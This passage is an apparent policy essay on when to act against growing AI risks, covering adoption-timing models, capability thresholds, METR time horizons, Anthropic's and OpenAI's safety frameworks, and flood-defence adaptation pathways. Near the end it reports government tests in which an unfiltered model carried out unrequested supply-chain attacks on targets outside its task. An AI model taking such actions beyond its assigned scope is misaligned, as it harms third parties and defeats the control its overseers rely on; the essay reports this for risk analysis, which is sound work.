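Finally, the comparison assumes that people take only one of the two measures. Suppose they could act early and then also take the late measure, which would avert the same share of whatever loss remained. Doing both would be best when that share was between 50 and 75 percent, and waiting alone would be best only above 75 percent. Being able to reverse the early measure also favors acting early. If people could recover half of what they spent on it when the danger proved unreal, late action would have to avert more than 79 percent of the loss for waiting to be the better choice.

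For a late-peaking risk, the requirement that late action still work is often the hardest to meet. In the six-year example, the countermeasure arrived when nearly half the danger had passed, so even a perfect one would avert only about half of the total, well short of 70 percent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, offers a general explanation for why late action should cost five times as much. A technology is easiest to steer before people know its effects. By the time they do, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and one of his examples was the motor car. When cars were new, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Governments could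 still have shaped cities and railways differently then, but nobody knew enough to tell them why they should.

The evidence dilemma concerns how strong the evidence is at each date. Collingridge's dilemma adds that wide use of a technology improves the evidence but also reduces the power to respond. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes a related difficulty, which legal scholars call the pacing problem: technology often changes too quickly for laws and regulators to keep up. Faster lawmaking would help with the pacing problem, but lawmakers would still not know which effects to legislate about.

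Collingridge's own remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Another would be to learn about a technology's effects before it spreads. Holding the technology back can give people time to study it, but they will learn nothing by waiting if the effects can be discovered only through use.

### When people learn as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that learning comes only from the passage of time. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy or a wave of cyberattacks. A disaster harms only the sectors that have switched, but some of them will be unable to switch back.

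If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. The probability μ that one is still to come falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the numerical example, the probability that the technology is harmful, μ, starts at 20 percent. If it is harmful, disaster strikes at a rate λ of 0.05 a year, which means an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8 percent, and after 40 it falls to 3 percent. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first.

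The example assumes that half the sectors could not switch back, that annual damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and that the discount rate is 4 percent. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their rule for when a sector should switch then gives these dates:

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
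| Half of the sectors have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, technology that improves faster takes longer to spread fully. In a sector that cannot switch back, the damage grows as fast as the technology improves. At a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology is also so valuable in the long run that a few years' delay matters little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

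The exact dates deserve little weight, because the figure of 500 comes from a growth rate just below the discount rate and would be only 83 at a discount rate of 5 percent. The constant rate λ is a more serious problem for late-peaking risks, because it makes quiet years informative from the start. If the hazard instead doubles every year, early quiet years are weak evidence of safety, so people who held the technology back during them would lose its benefits and learn very little.

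In this model, companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax for each sector or, where regulators lack the information to set one, a ban on the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

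### When people learn only from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans assumes the opposite, that people discover a technology's harms by using it. (He is a different economist from Li Gan.) His model has two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b, and if the technology is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people adopt, so people learn nothing by waiting if nobody uses the technology.

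Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and people count the second period at 90 percent of its value. Without learning, they should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose it is 30 percent, and they can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. Full use in the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, but it also reveals the truth. Seven times out of ten the technology is harmless, and a second period of use is then worth 0.9. This adds 0.63, so the trial is worth 0.43 overall. With μ as the probability of harm and δ as the weight on the second period, a trial is worthwhile if

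b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

which holds in this example up to a probability of about 39 percent.

If people cannot stop using the technology, a trial also risks locking in the harm. Gans contrasts learning from use with "lab learning", which needs no adoption, and classes Acemoglu and Lensman's model as lab learning. The table applies his payoffs to the same example and shows how much people should adopt in the first period. The last column assumes that a lab would detect a real harm half the time.

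| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | All | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |

When people learn whether a technology is harmful by using it irreversibly, optimists should be more careful than they would be without learning, and moderate pessimists should be bolder. For an optimist who puts the probability of harm at 20 percent, it makes sense to hold some uses back in case evidence of harm appears. A moderate pessimist who puts it at 27 percent has reason to try the technology in some uses, because otherwise nobody would find out that it was safe. If a lab can detect the harm, neither group has reason to adopt the technology early just to learn.

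The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works well for products such as drugs, whose effects stay much the same after release, and less well where people change their behaviour in response. A test might show that AI makes school assessment harder and students less motivated, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A new social media algorithm could look harmless at first but do harm once widely used. Gradual disempowerment raises the same problem, because a laboratory can't reproduce a labour market or a parliament. Developers can test for some other dangers before release, such as a model's ability to design weapons or its willingness to deceive its overseers.

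Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider methods such as beta testing, in which a limited group tries a product before its release, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial, then use any trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. Gans points out that such tests can produce a warning without any real adoption. They may therefore be the safest way to learn about harms that show up on a small scale.

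Gans's argument for early use is weaker for a late-peaking risk because it relies on harms coming to light soon after people start using the technology. Suppose full use in the first period would reveal a real harm only one time in ten. In the example with a 30 percent probability of harm, a trial without bad news would lower that probability only to 28 percent. This is still above 25 percent, so people would not adopt the technology afterwards, and the trial would have been a waste. A trial of today's AI could easily be this uninformative about a danger that appears only in much more capable systems.

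Climate change poses a similar difficulty. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2018) assume that people learn the long-run harm of warming from its effects, or from their absence. They find that the carbon price should rise faster than the economy while warming is too slight to reveal much, and more slowly once warming is large enough to be informative. In their model, a lack of visible damage doesn't justify delay when it is too early for damage to be visible.

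Learning from use is also worthless if nobody can act on the result. Gans worries that by the time a harm appears, one design may be so dominant that switching to a safer one is no longer practical. This happened with nuclear reactors, where early choices followed military needs. He recommends funding several approaches to AI in advance, even if most users choose the same one, and preparing ways to limit the damage, such as retraining programmes and stronger cybersecurity. These safeguards make early adoption less risky, but they also make learning less valuable, because an unforeseen harm would do less damage.

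### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn both by raising the level of a technology and by waiting at a given level. The two kinds of learning can interact. A side effect of today's systems may become visible only after several years, and a discovery about a stronger system may change how people interpret old tests of a weaker one. The level can never go down in the model, so raising it risks locking in a harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

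The technology is controlled by a company that knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the highest payoff in the worst case across all these possibilities.

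The answer is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would develop the technology itself, given only its own information, and forbids the company from going faster. The company faces no tax or other penalty below the limit. For example, a regulator might allow capability to reach level 2 this year, then raise the limit to 4 next year if it finds no problems in testing. Otherwise, the limit stays at 2.

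No policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by steering the technology itself, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The speed limit never does worse than that. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it goes more slowly, it must have seen something worrying or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that persuades it to slow down would be an even better reason for society to do so.

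A company's enthusiasm is much less informative than its caution, so the limit has to be firm. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied what can go wrong without a firm limit, using a model where the company learns only by developing the technology. If the harm would be rare and extreme, each stage without a disaster makes the company slightly more optimistic. It may stay just optimistic enough to continue long after a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. Under a simple tax on development, the outcome for society can be arbitrarily bad. A firm cap prevents this, a result especially relevant to risks that peak late.

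In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model, many policies would later give the regulator a reason to change the rules, and a company that foresaw this could speed up or slow down to influence the new ones. Among policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace, at least if the technology has a finite number of levels.

The guarantee protects the regulator when it knows little about the company, but not when it misjudges the danger. If it starts out believing that a harmful technology is almost certainly safe, the limit will be too loose. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals that might ignore the limit. In addition, the model assumes that the regulator can measure the level of the technology and enforce the limit. Gan's risk ceiling limits the hazard itself, which would be even harder to measure.

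Delay can also be worthwhile for reasons other than learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research or new laws, provided that making it safe is no easier at higher levels of the technology. Waiting then protects people even if they learn nothing from it, as in Gan's model.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now seems premature. They argue that stronger systems have not caused significant harm and that building them taught people a great deal. The second argument is stronger, because a risk that peaks late would also have done little harm so far. They leave open where a speed limit should be and who should set it. A regulator who suspects that the hazard rises steeply should raise the limit very little on the basis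 of a year without incident alone. The regulator should rely mainly on tests that would probably have found the danger if it were there.

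## Where to set thresholds for action

A regulator who raises a speed limit when test results are good also has to decide which result would make her hold it. If she waits until the result arrives, the company can argue that the test was unfair or the danger remote, and she will be under pressure to agree. She can commit herself beforehand by setting a threshold, a level of capability, risk or harm at which a stated action is due. If the threshold is the level at which the danger becomes serious, and work on a countermeasure starts only then, people will be unprotected for the whole of the countermeasure's lead time.

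### Working back from the danger level

Let X be the level at which protection must be ready, L the lead time in months, and D the number of months in which the capability doubles. Work on the protection has to start when the capability reaches

trigger = X × 2^(−L/D)

L/D is the number of doublings during the lead time. With a lead time of 12 months and a doubling time of 4 months, there are three doublings, so the trigger is one eighth of X. If the capability doubles every 7 months, there are about 1.7 doublings, and the trigger is about 30 percent of X.

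The same formula works for a hazard rate. In the six-year example, the hazard doubles every year. If a countermeasure takes three years to build and has to be ready for year four, when the hazard is 4 percent, people must start building it in year one, when the hazard is 0.5 percent.

Suppose a planner assumes a doubling time of 7 months when it is actually 4. She starts at 30 percent of X, expecting to have the year she needs, but the capability reaches X in just under 7 months. The countermeasure arrives about 5 months late, when the capability is already 2.4 times X. If she assumes 4 months and the doubling time is actually 7, she starts earlier, has 21 months, and finishes 9 months early. Finishing early wastes some money and may mean the countermeasure fits the danger less well, but finishing late leaves people exposed to a growing danger.

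Somebody has to judge X, the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes possible, because the formula does not supply it. Any error in that judgment becomes an error in the trigger. If the true danger level is half what the planner thought, she has one doubling time less to act.

### How fast the measured capability doubles

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely shared measure of capability called the time horizon. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work unattended.

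METR (2026) calculated doubling times for three periods in a January revision. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80 percent horizon. The table applies the trigger formula to each doubling time.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Trigger with a 6-month lead time | Trigger with a 12-month lead time |
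|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 53% of X | 28% of X |
| METR, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 38% of X | 14% of X |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80 percent horizon | 4.2 months | 37% of X | 14% of X |
| METR, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 24% of X | 6% of X |

For a measure that takes a year to prepare, the trigger could be about 6 percent of X or more than 25 percent, depending on the growth rate. The doubling time since 2023 alone has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the trigger anywhere from 9 to 21 percent of X. At the fastest rate, halving the lead time raises the trigger from 6 to 24 percent of X, so a government that drafts its emergency rules in advance can wait for much stronger evidence before using them.

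The trigger for action may be too high for existing tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks results, warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. With a 12-month lead time and a four-month doubling time, the trigger is 20 hours, which is above the range those tasks could reliably measure.

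Task lengths are also least certain for the long tasks. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and used estimates for the rest. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR enlarged and corrected its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

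Doubling a time horizon may not mean the same thing at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's new tasks, so the series since 2024 includes most of this easier range. Some of the fast growth may come from that range, in which case the 88.6-day doubling time would be too short for predicting future growth.

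In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes weaker results on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

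Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His objection has less force for cyberattacks, because a computer can check whether an attack on a piece of software succeeded, so tests with checkable answers are fairly good evidence about that danger. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI could run a research programme, and a threshold for that danger would be crossed too early if it relied on them.

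### Leaving room for error

To be fairly sure of starting in time, a planner has to allow for a model being more capable than its score indicates. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate. If she divides the trigger by 2.3, it falls from one eighth of X to about one eighteenth. At a four-month doubling time, this is equivalent to adding nearly five months to the lead time.

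Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not evaluate every important release. If tests are three months apart, a model can cross the trigger the day after one of them, which in effect adds three months to the lead time. Outsiders may also be looking at old models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

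Allowing for both measurement error and the three-month gap between tests lowers the trigger in the 160-hour example to about 5.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached that level by the end of 2025. For a danger of this kind, a threshold is no longer much use for deciding when to start a year-long project, because the project needs to start now. A threshold is still useful for measures that people can put in place within weeks.

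The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time halves, the planner has to square the trigger fraction, so one eighth becomes one sixty-fourth. AI that speeds up AI research could cause such a change, which is a reason to use the shortest plausible doubling time instead of the average.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A lower trigger leaves more time but causes more false alarms, in which people act on a danger that was not real. A higher one causes more missed alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what action costs and what it prevents. People who have to choose between acting now and not acting at all should act when

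probability of harm > cost ÷ (loss × share averted)

Suppose a company could delay a model for three months to improve its monitoring, at a cost of $240 million. Without the delay, criminals might use the model for a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage, and better monitoring would avert 60 percent of that damage. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of the attack is above $240 million ÷ ($20 billion × 0.6), or 2 percent. If a later response would also work, the threshold is higher because the delay has to be better than that option too.

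The company has to estimate the probability from tests. Suppose one new model in a hundred would lead to such an attack, and a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. A flag raises the probability of harm from 1 percent to about 8 percent. The delay is then well justified, even though 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms.

The company could also lower the score at which the test flags a model. The test would then catch 99 percent of the dangerous models but also flag 30 percent of the harmless ones. The table gives the average cost per model, including delays and attacks.

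| Policy | 1 in 100 models is dangerous | 5 in 100 models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never delay | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Delay every model | $320 million | $640 million |
| Delay if the score is above the higher cut-off | $118 million | $494 million |
| Delay if the score is above the lower cut-off | $155 million | $486 million |

The lower cut-off is better when more than about 4 percent of models are dangerous. A cut-off that is right in the early years of a late-peaking risk will therefore be too lax later, even if the test is just as good.

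Under this rule, the threshold depends on how much of the damage the decision-maker would bear. If the company would bear only 5 percent of the damage from an attack, its own threshold is 40 percent, twenty times the threshold for society as a whole. A company can therefore accept the same evidence as its regulator and still see no reason to act.

False alarms may also do more harm than the delays themselves, because after eleven of them staff and politicians may stop responding. Cheaper measures reduce this problem. A $12 million measure that averted a tenth of the loss would be worth taking at a probability of 0.6 percent, and few people would resent it if the danger turned out not to be real.

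For an existential catastrophe, the loss is so large that the rule gives a threshold close to zero, and no test can show that the risk is below it. The rule then establishes little more than that people should do something, so they have to compare how much risk each available measure would remove for the same money.

### Capability, risk and harm

A threshold can refer to what a model can do, to the estimated probability of harm, or to harm that has already happened.

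| Type of threshold | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can break into well-defended computer systems without help | Developers can test for it before release | It ignores how people use the model and how good the safeguards are |
| Estimated risk | The chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent a month | It refers directly to what people want to avoid | Estimates are unreliable and easy to dispute |
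| Observed harm | Attacks that used AI have done $1 billion of damage in a year | The evidence is strong | It comes too late if the harm is irreversible |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider limits on risk better founded in principle than limits on capability, but harder to check. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds to make decisions. This makes daily decisions simpler, but a capability threshold will be wrong if the risk estimate behind it was wrong.

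Google DeepMind's approach is similar. Shah and colleagues link each dangerous capability to a threshold score on a set of tests. A model that scores below the threshold needs no special safeguards against misuse, because it lacks the ability to cause severe harm. They would time the preparation of safeguards by forecasting when models will reach the threshold. The trigger formula does the same, assuming a constant doubling time.

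The cap in Gan's model is a threshold on estimated risk. It requires assessors who can tell a hazard of 1 percent a month from one of 3 percent, and nobody has shown that they can. An assessor who underestimates the hazard threefold would let a lab exceed the cap threefold without noticing. In Gan's full-speed scenario, though, the hazard grows so fast near the end that even a threefold error would change the date of the alarm by only a few months, although those months are part of the lead time.

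A threshold on observed harm is the weakest protection against a late-peaking risk. In the six-year example, an alarm triggered only by a catastrophe would almost certainly not go off in the first three years. Such a threshold works better for harms that people can repair. A company could track signs of actual harm in conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, and promise to change its model if those signs doubled.

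### What a test of one model can miss

A capability test examines one model at a time, so it can miss harms that depend on how many people and firms use AI, even if each model is safe by itself. Shah and colleagues call these structural risks, and define them as harms that would still have happened with a change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls.

If every firm in a country used the same AI model to replace 2 percent of its remaining staff each year, the firms would employ 18 percent fewer people after ten years. The model would never change, so a capability test would give the same reassuring result every time. No firm would have done anything unusual or crossed a threshold that its regulator would recognise.

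Limits on separate companies can fail in the same way. If five companies each stay just below a promised hazard limit of 0.01 a month, their combined hazard over a year is about 0.6, which gives a 45 percent probability of catastrophe. A government that wants to limit the total hazard has to set that total first and then divide it among the companies, as Gan does with the ceiling for three companies.

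For gradual disempowerment, a threshold would have to be set on a measure of society as a whole, such as labour's share of GDP. Even without knowing the critical level, a country could choose a provisional one that triggers an inquiry. An inquiry is a modest action, so the cost-loss rule justifies it on weak evidence.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or will stop. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause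 development and deployment. PC Gamer quotes the policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

The policy did lead to some action. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Those safeguards were ready, so the company never had to show whether it would pause.

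Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a more flexible response. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic changed how it would respond to a danger without relying on a test result or any other finding that the danger was smaller.

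Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments could be trusted.

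The cost-loss rule explains some of the company's reasoning. If five equally dangerous companies are racing and one pauses, it averts at most a fifth of the danger. The probability needed to justify pausing alone is therefore at least five times that needed to justify a joint pause at the same cost to the company. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A company that intends to pause only if others do should say so when it makes the promise, so that governments do not rely on a pause that will not happen.

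Anthropic lists three more versions by the end of May 2026, and another took effect in July. A company that can rewrite a threshold every few weeks can correct mistakes quickly, but it can also move the threshold whenever a model gets close. Outsiders have to read every version to find out which it has done.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Another threshold in the policy concerns the speed of AI research. In the July version, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, this threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned that by then it would have made its models harder to steal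 and would be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim with internal data. METR concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

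That interval includes the threshold, so the scores cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ord objected that one model, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he found an acceleration of about 1.4. The choice of measure makes an even bigger difference. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. People can feel far more productive at their own tasks than the company as a whole becomes, but a threshold based on such a survey would have been crossed long before one based on benchmarks.

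Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone with only public data would have thought the threshold was further away.

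Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in a filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argued four days later that it already had. By 10 November, Anthropic had updated the filing to treat the threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's Romanian news report *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The founders also told investors that safe development might require slower progress. But 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic gave no specific response in the filing and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

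The threshold made the company state its position in public, probably with help from outside scrutiny, but it worked less well as a trigger. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, it should have given some warning. Yet the company was still evaluating the implications when it announced the crossing, although it had planned to have the main safeguards ready by then. A somewhat lower threshold might not have helped much. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, so even if the company had set the trigger at 1.5 and acted on that document, it would have gained only weeks of warning.

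### OpenAI's Critical level

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level. For cyberattacks, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

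In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026).

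A "cannot rule out" threshold is stricter than one that requires proof of danger, because the developer must act unless it can show that the capability is absent. It has the same effect as using the upper end of a confidence interval. In this case it raised the alarm 25 days earlier. Other evidence came even earlier, in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September and announced wider access over the following days. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is consistent with the framework, which permits release if safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient, and most of the protection now depends on whether the restrictions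 hold.

Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest how much depends on OpenAI's cyber filters. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes trials of a pre-release version of the model with those filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. Because the filters were off, the tests show what behavior they need to contain, but not how well they contain it.

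About seven months passed between OpenAI's first use of the High level and its first declaration of the Critical level. A developer that started building safeguards for Critical when a model reached High would have had seven months to finish them. Some safeguards, such as filters and access lists, may take weeks. Security against the most capable thieves could well take a year, in which case the work would have had to start about five months before any model reached High.

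## Adapting in stages as a risk grows

A safeguard strong enough for one generation of AI models may be too weak for the next, so people who act at one threshold also need to know what to do next. Water managers face the same problem with rising seas. Some plan with adaptation pathways, which are sequences of measures in which managers switch from one measure to the next when they see a sign they have been monitoring for.

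### How adaptation pathways work

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a planning method for deep uncertainty, where planners cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Planners commit to some short-term actions and set up a framework for choosing later ones, rather than choosing one plan for the whole century.

Planners start by listing the measures that could meet their goal, such as keeping a town dry. For each measure, they identify the conditions under which it would stop meeting the goal, which Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call an adaptation tipping point. A sea wall might stop being high enough once the sea has risen by 40 centimetres, and engineers can know this without knowing whether the rise will take twenty years or eighty. The planners then choose signs to monitor and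 count back from each tipping point to work out when work on the next measure must begin.

Suppose a town has such a wall. It could raise the wall, which takes 5 years, or build a barrier across the river mouth, which takes 20.

| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | Start work if the sea rises 1 cm a year | Start work if the sea rises 2 cm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wall | 40 cm | Already built | Already built |
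| Higher wall | 70 cm | At 35 cm | At 30 cm |
| Barrier | 150 cm | At 50 cm | At 30 cm |

At the slower rate, the town starts raising the wall in year 35 and starts on the barrier in year 50. At the faster rate, it has to start both in year 15. If the town skips raising the wall, it has to start on the barrier in year 20 at the slower rate and immediately at the faster one. Planners often draw these routes like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where they can change from one to another.

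The town can put off paying for a barrier, but it should stop anyone from building on the land the barrier would need, so that it keeps the option of building one later. Planners also watch for opportunity tipping points, when a measure becomes newly possible or attractive, for example because engineers have found a cheaper design.

Long lead times still force people to decide before they are certain. ClimateChangePost recounts that the Dutch began strengthening dikes and building dams and storm barriers right after a flood disaster, and took about half a century to finish.

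### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences are a working example of adapting in stages. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

The plan has three phases. During the first two, which run until 2050, the Environment Agency and its partners mainly maintain and upgrade the existing defences. By 2040, they must also choose what to do about the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from tidal surges. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets a deadline of 2070 for having the chosen option in place, 30 years after the decision and during the last phase, from 2050 to 2100. The agency can move these dates if monitoring shows that the estuary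 is changing faster or more slowly than expected.

The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) mentions sea level, river flows, and people and property among them. Some indicators show whether the defences are coping. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that others help show whether the estuary is departing from the plan's assumptions, in which case the agency may need different measures. The agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the whole plan at least every ten.

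The agency's ten-year monitoring review, published in 2021, found that sea-level rise had accelerated over the last few decades. Most tidal defences were still in good condition, but climate change was making them deteriorate faster. The agency also needed to understand better how it would manage closures of the Thames Barrier. Faster sea-level rise and deterioration bring tipping points closer, so the current *Aims and objectives* call for quicker preparation for the barrier decision, although the deadline is still 2040.

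Other changes had little to do with how fast the sea was rising. In *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency cut its forecast of how much intertidal habitat the estuary would lose by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598. It also put more effort into helping some communities in the outer estuary live with flooding, because it expects the risk there to grow. The reviews have continued on schedule, and the agency added a summary of the 15-year review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) in August 2026.

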